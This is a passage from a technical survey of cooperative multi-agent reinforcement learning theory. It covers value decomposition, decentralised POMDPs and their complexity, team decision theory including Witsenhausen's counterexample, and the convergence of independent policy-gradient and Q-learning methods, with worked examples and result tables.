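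Their analysis covers a single state with known payoffs, so it has no Bellman target and cannot establish convergence over many steps. The instability theorem also fails in that setting. The loss is an average of squared errors, $\sum_a\mu(a)\,[y(a)-Q(a)]^2$, where $\mu$ is the exploration policy. According to the theorem, the loss curves downwards at a wrong solution where it equals zero. This is impossible because the loss is never negative, so any point where it equals zero is a global minimum.

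The proof also makes a familiar error. It assumes that if the current joint action isn't optimal, one agent can raise the payoff by switching to its part of the optimum. But in the paper's own game, if one agent alone switches from B to A at (B,B), the payoff falls from 0 to −12.

The experimental results are better than the theory. The full method learned the payoff table exactly and beat QMIX on several hard StarCraft and football tasks. But it also includes a curiosity bonus for exploration and a target based on the next joint action actually taken instead of the maximum. When Hu, Cui and colleagues removed the constraint from QMIX and changed nothing else, the result did very poorly on one of the StarCraft maps in this test. The success therefore seems to come from the whole training method. Since the target no longer contains a maximum, the updates move towards the value of the team's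 recent behaviour, not directly towards the fixed point of $T$.

### Separate Bellman updates for overlapping groups

Giving each small group of agents its own Bellman equation also avoids the projection. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this for every pair of agents. They assume that each agent's next local state depends only on its own state and action, and that the team's reward is a sum over pairs. Each pair can then learn from its own states, actions and rewards. They compare three operators, all of which are contractions: the joint one, a factored one that adds up the pairs' values and maximises over the team's joint action, and a regional one in which each pair maximises separately.

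All three converge because they are contractions, but they can converge to different functions. They converge to the same function if no agent belongs to two groups, but when groups overlap, the best action for the shared agent may differ from one group to another.

Suppose agent 2 belongs to one pair with agent 1 and another with agent 3. It first moves to a quiet site or a busy one and stays there. At the quiet site, each pair earns 0.7 per step whatever it does. At the busy site, agent 2 can help only one pair per step, and that pair earns 1 while the other earns nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$, the quiet site is worth 14 to the team and the busy site 10. But each pair learns a value of 7 for the quiet site and 10 for the busy site, because it assumes agent 2 will always help it. These values sum to 14 for the quiet site and 20 for the busy one, so the team picks the busy site.

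Amaya-Corredor and colleagues include this gap in their error bound and argue that exchanging messages when choosing actions partly compensates for it. It doesn't in this example, because the team already maximises the summed values exactly and the error is in the values themselves. The factored operator maximises over joint actions, so it never assumes that one agent takes two different actions at once. However, its output is generally not a sum of pair functions, and storing it as one requires the projection again.

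### What if the optimal function is additive?

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives a convergence proof for the case where the class contains $Q^*$. The method learns a reward function from experts who each judge one agent, then trains the team with QMIX. The theorem, however, covers a sum of individual functions instead of QMIX. It assumes that $Q^*$ is such a sum and that the projection $\Pi$ is linear and never enlarges the maximum norm. Under these assumptions, $\Pi T$ is a contraction with $Q^*$ as its fixed point.

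The projection calculation shows that ordinary least squares with uniform data violates the last assumption. Every other linear projection onto additive functions also violates it if two agents have at least two actions each. Averaging any such projection over all relabellings of the agents' actions gives the uniform least-squares projection, and averaging cannot raise the largest stretching factor. With two actions each, the factor is therefore at least 1.5 whatever the weights.

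The assumption is also essential to the conclusion. Change the two-state game so that the team earns 8 when both agents choose B and move to the dead end. With $\gamma=0.9$, always choosing A is still optimal and worth 10. The optimal values are 10 for (A,A), 9 for the mixed choices and 8 for (B,B), which is exactly additive. With uniform data, the fits for (A,A) and (B,B) are

$$-1.25+1.125V\qquad\text{and}\qquad5.75+0.225V.$$

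The mixed choices always lie halfway between the two. Starting from $V=0$, the estimate rises to 5.75, 7.04 and 7.33 and converges to about 7.42. At that point (B,B) looks better than (A,A), so the team gets 8 instead of 10. Starting above 10, the estimate grows without limit. The true value is a fixed point, but any error around it grows by 12.5% per round, so learning reaches it only if it starts at exactly 10. Using smaller learning steps leaves the stable and unstable points the same. Mu and colleagues' first assumption holds in this game, yet $Q_k$ doesn't converge to $Q^*$.

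## What happens when agents have different information?

The proofs so far assume that every agent sees the full state. But two robots pushing a box may each have only their own camera and no time to compare what they see. Limited sight makes decisions harder for a single robot too, but the members of a team may also know different things.

The standard model for agents with different information is the decentralised partially observable MDP, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines it by adding private observations to the multi-agent MDP. After a joint action $a$ in state $s$, the system moves to $s'$ and gives each agent $i$ an observation $z_i$, with joint probability $P(s',z\mid s,a)$. Agent $i$'s history $h_i$ lists its own past actions and observations. A decision rule $d_i$ assigns an action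 to every history the agent might have, and a policy gives each agent one decision rule per time step.

A single agent that cannot observe the full state faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The agent can replace its history with a belief, meaning a probability for each state, and Bellman's argument works with beliefs in place of states. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that teams generally have no such summary of their histories.

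### Why an agent's own history is not enough

Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in machine X or machine Y. Two mechanics each receive a report that names the right machine 80% of the time, independently of the other's. Each goes to one machine, and the team earns 1 if both go to the faulty one. Mechanic 1's report says X, so X is faulty with probability 0.8. The value of going there still depends on mechanic 2's decision rule:

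| Mechanic 2's rule | Value of going to X | Value of going to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Follow its own report | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Always go to X | 0.80 | 0 |
| Always go to Y | 0 | 0.20 |

Mechanic 1 has the same history and belief in every row, but its best action changes. A function of its history and action alone cannot give the right value for all three partners.

The team can also get stuck with a policy that is not its best. If both mechanics always go to X, they earn 0.5, and neither can improve this alone, because going to Y is useless while the other is at X. If both follow their reports, they earn 0.64, the most they can earn without talking. If they could compare reports first, they would earn 0.8.

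They would also earn 0.8 if mechanic 2 could see where mechanic 1 went and follow. Reacting to mechanic 1's choice raises the value the team can reach because that choice reveals mechanic 1's report. With full state information, reacting to earlier agents' actions never raises that value. Serialising the actions themselves would therefore solve an easier problem than the one the team faces.

### Planning with decision rules

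Bellman's principle returns if a central planner chooses decision rules in advance and the agents later apply them to whatever they observe. The planner never sees the observations. What it can track is the occupancy state, the joint probability of the hidden state and all the agents' histories under the rules chosen so far:

$$\eta_t(s,h)=\Pr(s_t=s,\ h_t=h\mid d_0,\dots,d_{t-1}).$$

Once the mechanics have their reports, the occupancy state has eight entries, such as 0.32 for a fault in X with two correct reports and 0.02 for a fault in X with two wrong ones.

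Given the occupancy state and the next joint rule $d$, the planner can compute the expected reward $R(\eta,d)=\sum_{s,h}\eta(s,h)\,r(s,d(h))$ and the next occupancy state $F(\eta,d)$ exactly. It therefore faces a deterministic MDP in which occupancy states are the states and joint rules are the actions. For a problem that lasts $\ell$ steps, the optimality equation is

$$V_t(\eta)=\max_d\big[R(\eta,d)+\gamma V_{t+1}(F(\eta,d))\big],\qquad V_\ell=0.$$

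Working back from the last step gives a globally optimal policy. The agents can then carry it out without the planner, since each only has to look up the action for its own history.

The difficulty is the number of rules. An agent with two actions and two observations has $4^t$ possible histories at step $t$. After three steps it has 64 histories and $2^{64}$ rules, about $1.8\times10^{19}$. Two such agents have about $3.4\times10^{38}$ pairs of rules, and the maximum in the equation covers all of them.

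### Choosing one agent's rule at a time

*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* breaks this maximum into smaller ones. The planner chooses a rule for agent 1, then one for agent 2 and so on, although the agents still act simultaneously. The optimal value is unchanged because the nested maxima equal the joint maximum, as in serialisation with full information.

When the planner chooses mechanic 2's rule, it knows mechanic 1's *rule*, but mechanic 2 will not see mechanic 1's report or action. Mechanic 2's best rule gives 0.5 if mechanic 1 always goes to X and 0.64 if mechanic 1 follows its report, so the planner has mechanic 1 follow its report.

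A single choice also becomes much cheaper. Suppose the planner fixes everything that comes after agent $i$'s choice, including the rules of the agents who choose later in the same time step. Let $\beta(s,h,a_i)$ be the resulting value when the state is $s$, the histories are $h$ and agent $i$ plays $a_i$. The planner can then find the best action for each private history separately:

$$d_i(h_i)\in\arg\max_{a_i}\sum_{s,h_{-i}}\eta(s,h)\,\beta(s,h,a_i).$$

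With 64 histories and two actions, this means comparing 128 options instead of $2^{64}$ rules. But the planner has to make $n\ell$ choices in a row instead of $\ell$.

The paper describes this as a reduction from doubly exponential to polynomial complexity. The complexity is polynomial in the size of the occupancy state, which grows exponentially with time, and in the number of functions $\beta$ that the planner considers. Each function represents one way of continuing, and an exact solution may need an enormous number of them.

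The algorithm in the paper's experiments, a version of oSARSA, keeps only one function per step, which describes the current policy. Its greedy choice is therefore a best response to the rules currently in place. It starts from a "blind" policy, which ignores observations. If that policy sends both mechanics to X, greedy choices alone will never change it. To get unstuck, the algorithm explores at random and sometimes accepts a worse policy. According to the paper, the algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the optimum in the long run.

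### How well does sequential planning work?

The experiments compared this algorithm with a version that chooses all the agents' rules together, and with independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns separately. Each run had an hour on one processor core. The table covers some of the test problems and gives the total reward from the best of three runs on each. In the tiger problem, agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one.

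| Problem | Agents | Steps | One rule at a time | All rules together | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 2 | 100 | 2366.21 | 1895.16 | 560.16 |
| Mars rovers | 2 | 100 | 255.18 | out of time | 124.73 |
| Tiger | 2 | 100 | 170.91 | 169.30 | −165.42 |
| Recycling robots | 2 | 100 | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.72 |
| Recycling robots | 7 | 10 | 185.50 | out of time | 91.07 |
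| Tiger | 5 | 10 | 2.41 | out of time | −131.91 |

Choosing one rule at a time did at least as well as the other version in every test. Its advantage was clearest with more agents or longer horizons, and the two often tied on the easier two-agent problems.

Some results for larger teams are not optimal, however. With five agents, the tiger scores for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps were −4, 3.84, −0.16, −5.43 and 2.41. Because the two doors are interchangeable, the team could earn at least 7.68 over eight steps by repeating its four-step policy, swapping left and right the second time if that helps. Sequential planning preserves the optimum in theory, but after an hour of search the algorithm had found only a policy scoring −5.43.

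### What do the complexity results rule out?

Bernstein and colleagues show that exact planning gets much harder when information is divided among agents. For a finite horizon shorter than the number of states, solving an MDP is P-complete, so it can be done in polynomial time. Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. Solving a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP, and exact algorithms probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

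The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether an $m$ by $m$ grid can be filled with tiles so that all neighbouring tiles are compatible. In the team problem, the environment picks two positions and shows each agent only one of them, bit by bit. Each agent names a tile, and the team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling. The team can avoid any expected loss only if a valid tiling exists and both agents have memorised the same one.

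For a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, the game lasts about 40 steps, but each agent's rule must cover 1,048,576 positions, which makes the solution far larger than the problem's description. An agent also can't adapt its tile to the other agent's position, so the two rules must be compatible for every pair of positions.

The result still holds for three or more agents whose combined observations always reveal the state. In the proof, the third agent sees everything but can't act usefully or tell the others what it sees. The agents who need the information therefore lack it, even though the team as a whole has it.

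Planning for Dec-POMDPs over an infinite horizon is undecidable under several definitions of optimality, because Dec-POMDPs include single-agent POMDPs, for which the problem is already undecidable. No algorithm can therefore answer every case. Discounting still allows approximate planning, because rewards far in the future hardly matter. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, ignoring everything after 44 steps changes a policy's value by less than 0.1, though the remaining finite problem can still be very hard.

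Some special cases are easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem is NP-complete when each agent has its own local state, no agent affects another's state or observations, and the agents' combined observations always reveal the full state. Each agent can then act on its current local state instead of its whole history, so a policy is short enough to check quickly. The paper leaves open whether the problem is still easier than the general case when the combined observations don't reveal the full state. But even finding the optimal policy for a single decision by two agents with private information is NP-hard if one has at least two actions and the other at least three.

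### When is agent-by-agent optimality enough?

Team decision theory, which grew out of economics and control theory in the 1950s and 1960s, has a condition that removes the traps. The aim is usually to minimise a cost $c(\omega,u)$, where $\omega$ is everything random and $u_i=g_i(y_i)$ is agent $i$'s action after it observes $y_i$. The team is static if no agent's action affects what another agent observes.

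Radner proved that in a static team whose cost is convex and differentiable in the actions, any policy that is agent-by-agent optimal is globally optimal, given some technical conditions. The proof compares such a policy with any rival policy, whose actions are $u_i'$. A convex function lies above its tangents, so

$$c(\omega,u')\ge c(\omega,u)+\sum_i\frac{\partial c}{\partial u_i}(\omega,u)\,(u_i'-u_i).$$

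The difference $u_i'-u_i$ is fixed once $y_i$ is known, and the derivative averages to zero given $y_i$ because agent $i$ has already chosen its best action for that observation. Every term in the sum therefore averages to zero, so the rival's expected cost is at least as high. The technical conditions ensure that these averages exist. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) calls Radner's original version restrictive and credits Krainak and colleagues with relaxing it.

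For example, suppose two agents each read a hidden number $x$ with some error and choose actions to minimise the expected value of $(x-u_1-u_2)^2+u_1^2+u_2^2$. Let $x$ and both errors be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If one agent multiplies its reading by $k$, the other's best reply is to multiply its own by $(1-k)/4$. If the agents take turns replying this way, starting from $k=0$, their multipliers are 0.25, 0.1875, 0.2031 and so on, converging to 0.2. By Radner's theorem, no pair of rules, linear or non-linear, does better than both agents multiplying their readings by 0.2.

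The cost's convexity and differentiability both matter. The function $|u_1-u_2|+\tfrac12|u_1+u_2|$ is convex but not differentiable everywhere. At $(1,1)$ its value is 1, and neither agent can lower it by changing only its own action, although the value at $(0,0)$ is 0. The mechanics' game lacks convexity. Letting the mechanics randomise doesn't help, because the reward then contains products of their probabilities, which are neither convex nor concave.

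*Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) extends the theorem to some costs that are not always convex. It is enough for the expected cost to be convex given the agents' combined observations.

### Actions that carry information

Radner's theorem can fail when one agent's action changes what another observes, even if the cost is quadratic. Hans Witsenhausen's counterexample of 1968 has only two agents and two decisions. Agent 1 sees a number $X_0$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and moves it to $X_1$. Agent 2 sees $X_1$ plus noise with variance 1 and makes a guess $U_2$. The team minimises

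$$\mathbb{E}\big[k^2(X_1-X_0)^2+(X_1-U_2)^2\big].$$

The classic case has $\sigma=5$ and $k=0.2$, so moving the number is cheap. If either agent uses a linear rule, the other's best reply is also linear. Agents that start with linear rules and best-respond in turn will therefore never leave them. The best linear pair costs 0.96 by direct calculation. (*A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2014) lists a slightly higher figure, 0.961852.)

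In Witsenhausen's alternative, agent 1 moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. Agent 2 then only has to tell 5 from −5, which is easy when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The total cost is 0.404, nearly all of it from moving the number. Policies with several sloped steps reduce the total cost to 0.167. The best linear pair has a total cost nearly six times as high, even though it is agent-by-agent optimal.

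Agent 1's action here sets the number and also lets agent 2 learn what it is. Control theorists call this signalling. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) show that step-like policies can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor in variants with bounded noise.

One way to analyse such a problem is to make it static by drawing the observations from a fixed distribution and multiplying the cost by a factor that corrects for how the actions would have changed the observations' probabilities. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) proves that agent-by-agent conditions guarantee a global optimum if the new cost is convex in all the actions. In Witsenhausen's problem, the correction factor makes the new cost non-convex.

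Without convexity, the equilibrium may still be optimal, but this is not guaranteed. Yüksel and Saldi give a closely related problem, also non-convex, in which agent 1 sends a noisy message about a number and agent 2 estimates the number. Linear rules are optimal in that problem. They are also optimal in linear-quadratic problems with normally distributed noise if every agent whose observations depend on another agent's action also knows what that other agent knew, which leaves agents no reason to signal.

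In October 2026, Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, settled exactly when linear policies are optimal in the original problem. If $\sigma\le\tfrac12$, they are optimal for every $k>0$. For larger $\sigma$, they are optimal only if

$$k\ge(2-q)\sqrt{1-q^2},\qquad\text{where }\sigma^2q(2-q)(1+q)^2=1\text{ and }0<q<1.$$

For $\sigma=5$ the threshold is about 1.98, nearly ten times the classic value of $k$. When $k$ is below the threshold, the ratio $X_1/X_0$ in an optimal policy has no limit as $X_0$ grows, so no function made of finitely many polynomial pieces can be exactly optimal, though one may come very close.

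### Do independent policies themselves fall short?

Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action-Graph Policies* that agents with private information do badly because they choose independently. Their remedy is a neural network that links every action available to every agent. The agents run it before acting, and it gives each of them a summary, called a coordination context. Then all agents act at once. The network's inputs include every agent's observation, so the context can also tell an agent what the others saw, and any improvement may come partly from that information.

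In a one-step game, independence cannot reduce the achievable value if the information stays the same. As with full state information, randomising, with or without a shared coin, only mixes several sets of deterministic rules, and the best set does at least as well as the mixture. Yüksel and Saldi prove this for static teams in general. If a product policy falls short of some benchmark, the benchmark must therefore use more information. The examples in *Action-Graph Policies* bear this out:

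| Task | Best product policy with the agents' own information | Benchmark | Reason for the reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents must both match a hidden bit | 0.5 | 1 | The benchmark sees the bit |
| Payoffs of 3 for (0,0), 2 for (1,1), −1 otherwise | 3 | 3 | Agents ignore a shared term and get 2 |
| Exactly two of five agents must act | 1 | 1 | All five must act with the same probability |

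In the hidden-bit game, a central planner who can't see the bit also earns at most 0.5. In the second game, always playing (0,0) is a product policy. The agents miss it only because they maximise their individual terms instead of the total value, which also includes a term for the pair.

For the third task, Gupta and colleagues calculate a maximum success rate of 0.3456 for independent policies. But that maximum applies only if every agent acts with the same probability. If the team agrees beforehand that agents 1 and 2 will act and the others won't, it always succeeds.

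Another of their theorems compares probability distributions instead of rewards. Exactly one of $N$ agents must act, and the target policy picks that agent at random. No product policy can reproduce this distribution, although one that always picks agent 1 earns the same reward. The theorem gives a lower bound of $\log N$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target, but the calculation in its proof gives a smaller minimum, $(N-1)\log\frac{N}{N-1}$. For ten agents, this minimum is 0.95, while $\log10\approx2.30$.

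In the proof, Action-Graph Policies also receive a random number that all agents share. The network as described has no such input, and the agents in this game observe nothing, so their contexts are constant and their joint policy is itself a product policy. The network would need an added source of shared randomness to match the target.

In the main experiment, six agents each see a private random signal between 0 and 1, and the team succeeds only if exactly the two agents with the highest signals act. If each agent acts only when its signal exceeds two thirds, the team succeeds 32.9% of the time. Action-Graph Policies succeeded 95.7% of the time, and the other learning methods succeeded between 23.2% and 45.0% of the time.

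Performance collapsed when Gupta and colleagues removed the links between agents. They attribute the gains to modelling how actions depend on one another, but removing the links also stops the agents from learning one another's signals. A fairer test would give every agent all six signals under every method. Each agent could then act exactly when its own signal is among the top two, and this product policy would always succeed.

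## Do the guarantees survive gradient learning, sampling and continuous actions?

Most of the proofs so far assume that an agent can switch directly to its best action. Deep-learning methods instead adjust a policy's parameters in small steps, using samples to estimate the direction that raises the return fastest. With exact gradients, a single learner still reaches the optimum. Independent learners in a team are generally guaranteed to reach only a Nash equilibrium, except in one class of continuous-action problems.

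### One learner with exact gradients

A softmax policy has a parameter $\theta(s,a)$ for each action in each state and plays actions with probability proportional to $\exp\theta(s,a)$. The gradient of the return is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(s,a)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a),$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$. An action's parameter therefore rises if the action is better than the policy's average.

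The return is not a concave function of the parameters, so it could in principle have poor local maxima. A version of Bellman's argument rules them out when the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. For any rival policy $\sigma$,

$$J(\sigma)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d_\sigma(s)\,\sigma(a\mid s)A_\pi(s,a)\le\max_s\frac{d_\sigma(s)}{d_\pi(s)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\max_aA_\pi(s,a).$$

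The last sum, with its factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, is the fastest rate at which the return can rise as the policy shifts probability towards better actions. If that rate is zero, no other policy has a higher return. This property, called gradient domination, requires $d_\pi(s)>0$ in every state, so the proofs usually assume that an episode can start in any state.

Softmax needs a further argument because its gradient also vanishes when a good action's probability approaches zero. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the gap to the optimum still shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates. With a single state, if the gap is $\delta$ and the best action has probability at least $c$, the gradient is at least $c\delta$. A small step reduces the gap by an amount proportional to the squared gradient, so the gap falls roughly like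 $1/(c^2t)$.

The constant $c$ can be tiny. Suppose one central learner chooses the joint action in the game with payoffs 2, 1, 1 and 8, starting with a probability of one in a million on (B,B) and nearly all the rest on (A,A). With a step size of 0.1, it needs about 830,000 exact updates before it plays (B,B) half the time. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs much worse cases with only three actions. A penalty that keeps probabilities away from zero reduces the number of updates to a polynomial, according to the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023).

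### Why two learners can stop at a poor equilibrium

Now let two independent agents play the same game, with agent 1 choosing B with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$. The expected payoff is

$$J=2-p-q+8pq,\qquad\frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=8q-1,\qquad\frac{\partial J}{\partial q}=8p-1.$$

At $p=q=0$ both derivatives are −1. Neither probability can go below zero, so gradient ascent stays at (A,A) and the team earns 2 instead of 8.

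Gradient domination still holds for each agent separately. With $q=0$ fixed, it correctly implies that agent 1 has no better policy. It doesn't hold for the pair, because independent agents cannot move probability directly from (A,A) to (B,B). A central learner that moves a small probability $\varepsilon$ this way gains $6\varepsilon$. If the two agents each raise their probability of B by $\varepsilon$, they reach (B,B) only $\varepsilon^2$ of the time and mismatch nearly $2\varepsilon$ of the time. Their payoff changes by $-2\varepsilon+8\varepsilon^2$, which is a loss for any $\varepsilon$ below one quarter.

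With small steps, the team ends at (A,A) if $p+q$ starts below $1/4$ and at (B,B) if it starts above. About 3% of uniformly random starts lead to the trap at (A,A). If mismatches give a reward of $-100$ instead of $1$, that share rises to 47%.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves in general that if every policy visits every state, the points where gradient ascent can stop are exactly the Nash equilibria. The paper also shows that strict equilibria, where any agent that deviates alone does worse, are local maxima of the team's return. Learners that start close enough to a strict equilibrium converge to it, even if its return is low. Equilibria in which every agent gives every action positive probability, such as $p=q=1/8$ here, are saddle points.

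### Convergence rates in Markov potential games

Most convergence results of this kind cover Markov potential games, which include teams with a shared reward. The agents in these games may have different rewards, but whenever one agent alone changes its policy, a single function $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's value. For a team, $\Phi$ is the team's value.

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that independent learners taking exact gradient steps reach an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy alone, in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The agents can all update at once because their separate steps add up to a single gradient step on $\Phi$, and if the steps are small enough, the interaction between them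 is too weak to cancel the gain. By contrast, in Bertsekas's example of two agents who made things worse by switching together, each agent jumped all the way to its best reply.

The step count in *Gradient play in stochastic games* grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, not their product. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) removes the explicit dependence on the number of states.

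Natural policy gradient, which rescales each step so that the probabilities of rare actions can recover faster, converges faster still. In *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) reduce the number of steps to order $1/\varepsilon$, under technical assumptions that include a gap between each agent's best and second-best actions. They note that this matches the order for a single agent, but in that case $\varepsilon$ measures the distance from the optimum, whereas for a team it measures only the distance from an equilibrium.

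Sampling makes learning slower. Leonardos and colleagues need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ samples for an error of $\varepsilon$, so halving the error takes 64 times as many. The 2022 paper on large-scale games reduces this to $1/\varepsilon^5$, even with function approximation. Learning has become faster, but the goal is the same, and *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (2026) still measures success by how much agents could gain by deviating alone.

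### Do better networks remove the local optima?

Ye and colleagues prove that gradient learning can get trapped at a suboptimal policy even with a sufficiently flexible network. In their example, two agents have the same $k$ actions, and the reward is $j$ if both choose action $j$ and zero if they differ. Every matching pair is a local optimum, because moving a small probability $\varepsilon$ to other actions loses an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ and gains at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The $k-1$ pairs other than the best one are therefore suboptimal traps. Each trap has a region of starting parameters, with positive volume, that gradient descent with small steps never leaves. This holds for any smooth parameterisation with bounded derivatives that can represent every product policy.

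The theorem doesn't cover softmax policies, because they can approach a deterministic policy but never equal it. They still have the same problem. In the game with payoffs 2, 1, 1 and 8, if both agents start out choosing B with probability below $1/8$, both keep lowering that probability.

Value decomposition under IGM has similar local minima, even if the function class contains every possible team function. In QPLEX, for example, the best fit for a wrong ranking of the agents' actions is a local minimum, because a small change in the parameters doesn't change the ranking and so cannot reduce the error.

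Ye and colleagues use this argument to show that gradient descent can stop at a suboptimal policy. The result is consistent with the convergence theorem for fitted Q-iteration over the full IGM class, which assumes every round finds the best fit in the whole class. It is weaker than their policy-gradient result because it guarantees failure from some set of starting points, but not from a region with positive volume.

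### Serialise, then distil

Their remedy is to train on the serialised problem, where agent 2 sees agent 1's choice, and then train separate policies to imitate the result. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the probabilities that agent 2 answers A and B with B. The payoff becomes

$$J=(1-p)(2-q_A)+p\,(1+7q_B).$$

The derivative with respect to $q_B$ is $7p$, which is positive whenever agent 1 plays B at all. Agent 2 therefore learns to play B in response to B. Once $q_B$ exceeds about $1/7$, agent 1 gains by playing B more often, so the agents are no longer trapped.

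Learning can still take a very long time. Suppose softmax agents start with all three probabilities at 1%. Agent 1 chooses B less and less often while agent 2 is still learning the reply, so by the time B becomes worthwhile, its probability has fallen by a factor of tens of thousands. The single-agent theorem avoids this by assuming that training can start in any state. In the serialised problem, that means some episodes must start with agent 1 having already chosen B.

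The second stage, distillation, trains each agent to predict its own part of the coordinated policy from its own information. The best prediction matches how often the agent takes each action under that policy, given that information. If each agent has full state information and the coordinated policy is deterministic, the distilled agents can reproduce it exactly, but they cannot reproduce a policy that relies on shared randomness.

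Private information makes the loss harder to avoid. In the two-mechanics example, the serialised policy can earn 0.8 by having mechanic 2 copy mechanic 1. After distillation, mechanic 2 has only its own report, which agrees with mechanic 1's 68% of the time. If it follows its report with that probability, the team earns about 0.49, less than if both always went to the same machine. If it always takes the likelier action, the team earns 0.64, the best possible without communication.

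With PPO as its single-agent algorithm, Ye and colleagues' method found the best joint action in all ten small payoff tables of a combined test, while VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, QPLEX, MAPPO and HAPPO each failed on at least one. They also designed a StarCraft battle with a trap. Three units must all fire at an exploding enemy before it reaches them, but a nearer, weaker enemy is a tempting target. If only one unit switches to the exploding enemy, the explosion still happens and the weaker enemy takes longer to kill. Their method learned to avoid the trap after about 4 million steps, but MAPPO did not.

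The main comparison shows six StarCraft maps, including this one. The method beat MAPPO on four of them and HAPPO on five. It also beat both on the hardest of three football tasks. The distilled policies performed about as well as the serialised ones, so relying on private information seems to have reduced performance little in these games. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

### Can independent learners find the optimum from samples?

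Distillation requires joint training, but some agents have to learn while observing only the state, their own actions and their own costs. If these agents learn by best reply, they can reach an equilibrium but have no incentive to leave a bad one.

Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, illustrate this with a game in which the team's cost is $a>0$ if both agents choose action 1, $-a$ if both choose action 2, and $a+1$ if they differ. If the agents start with different actions and always switch to their best replies at the same time, they swap actions forever. Random inertia, where an agent sometimes keeps its old policy, breaks the cycle. But if both agents have the same inertia, they are equally likely to end at either equilibrium, and the difference in cost between the two grows without limit as $a$ increases.

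Their algorithm adds a memory of past performance:

1. All agents keep their policies fixed for a long phase, apart from occasional random actions. Each runs Q-learning as if it were alone, which works because the others aren't changing their policies.
2. At the end of the phase, each agent adds up its estimated costs over all states to get a score.
3. The agent compares this score with its best score from the last $W$ phases, allowing a small tolerance.
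4. If the score is good enough, the agent usually keeps its policy or moves to a best reply, and tries a random policy with a small probability $\gamma_e$. If not, it tries a random policy with a much larger probability $\kappa$.

A team at a poor equilibrium keeps searching once its agents remember something better, and it rarely leaves the optimum once there. For any $\varepsilon>0$, suitable settings make the team play an optimal policy with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in every sufficiently late phase. This guarantee requires that some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe it as the first such guarantee, to their knowledge, for independent learners in teams with changing states. Because the agents must keep experimenting, the team never settles permanently.

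The method was tested on a team with two agents, two states and two actions. Each agent has four deterministic policies, and only one of the 16 joint policies is optimal. Three others are suboptimal equilibria. Each phase lasted between 5,000 and 10,000 steps.

| How agents judge and search | Share of phases at the optimum, $\gamma_e=0.05$ | Share at $\gamma_e=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered scores, best replies with some random search | 64% | 97% |
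| Remembered scores, fully random search when dissatisfied | 43% | 95% |
| Preset target, best replies with some random search | 65% | 98% |
| Preset target, random search without best replies | 24% | 91% |

Setting the target in advance also allows a stronger guarantee, that the team converges to an optimal policy with probability 1. But this requires knowing a cost that separates optimal policies from all others.

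The search quickly becomes impractical as the problem grows. With ten states and five actions, an agent has 9,765,625 deterministic policies, so two agents have about 95 trillion joint policies. The proof relies on the agents eventually trying the right pair of policies at random, not on best replies, though those may shorten the search.

The proof also requires a very long memory. For the fully random search in the table, with $\gamma_e=0.001$, each agent must remember at least 386 million phases for a guarantee of 90%. The simulation did well with 50, so the proof's requirement is far stricter than this small example needs.

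Larger state spaces have so far come with weaker guarantees. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Space Stochastic Games* (Altabaa, Yongacoglu and Yüksel, 2023), each agent sorts a continuous state into finitely many bins and runs Q-learning on the bins. With fine enough bins, the agent's policy updates are close to best replies. But the algorithm keeps no record of better outcomes, so it can stay at a poor equilibrium. The action sets are also still finite.

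### Continuous actions without traps

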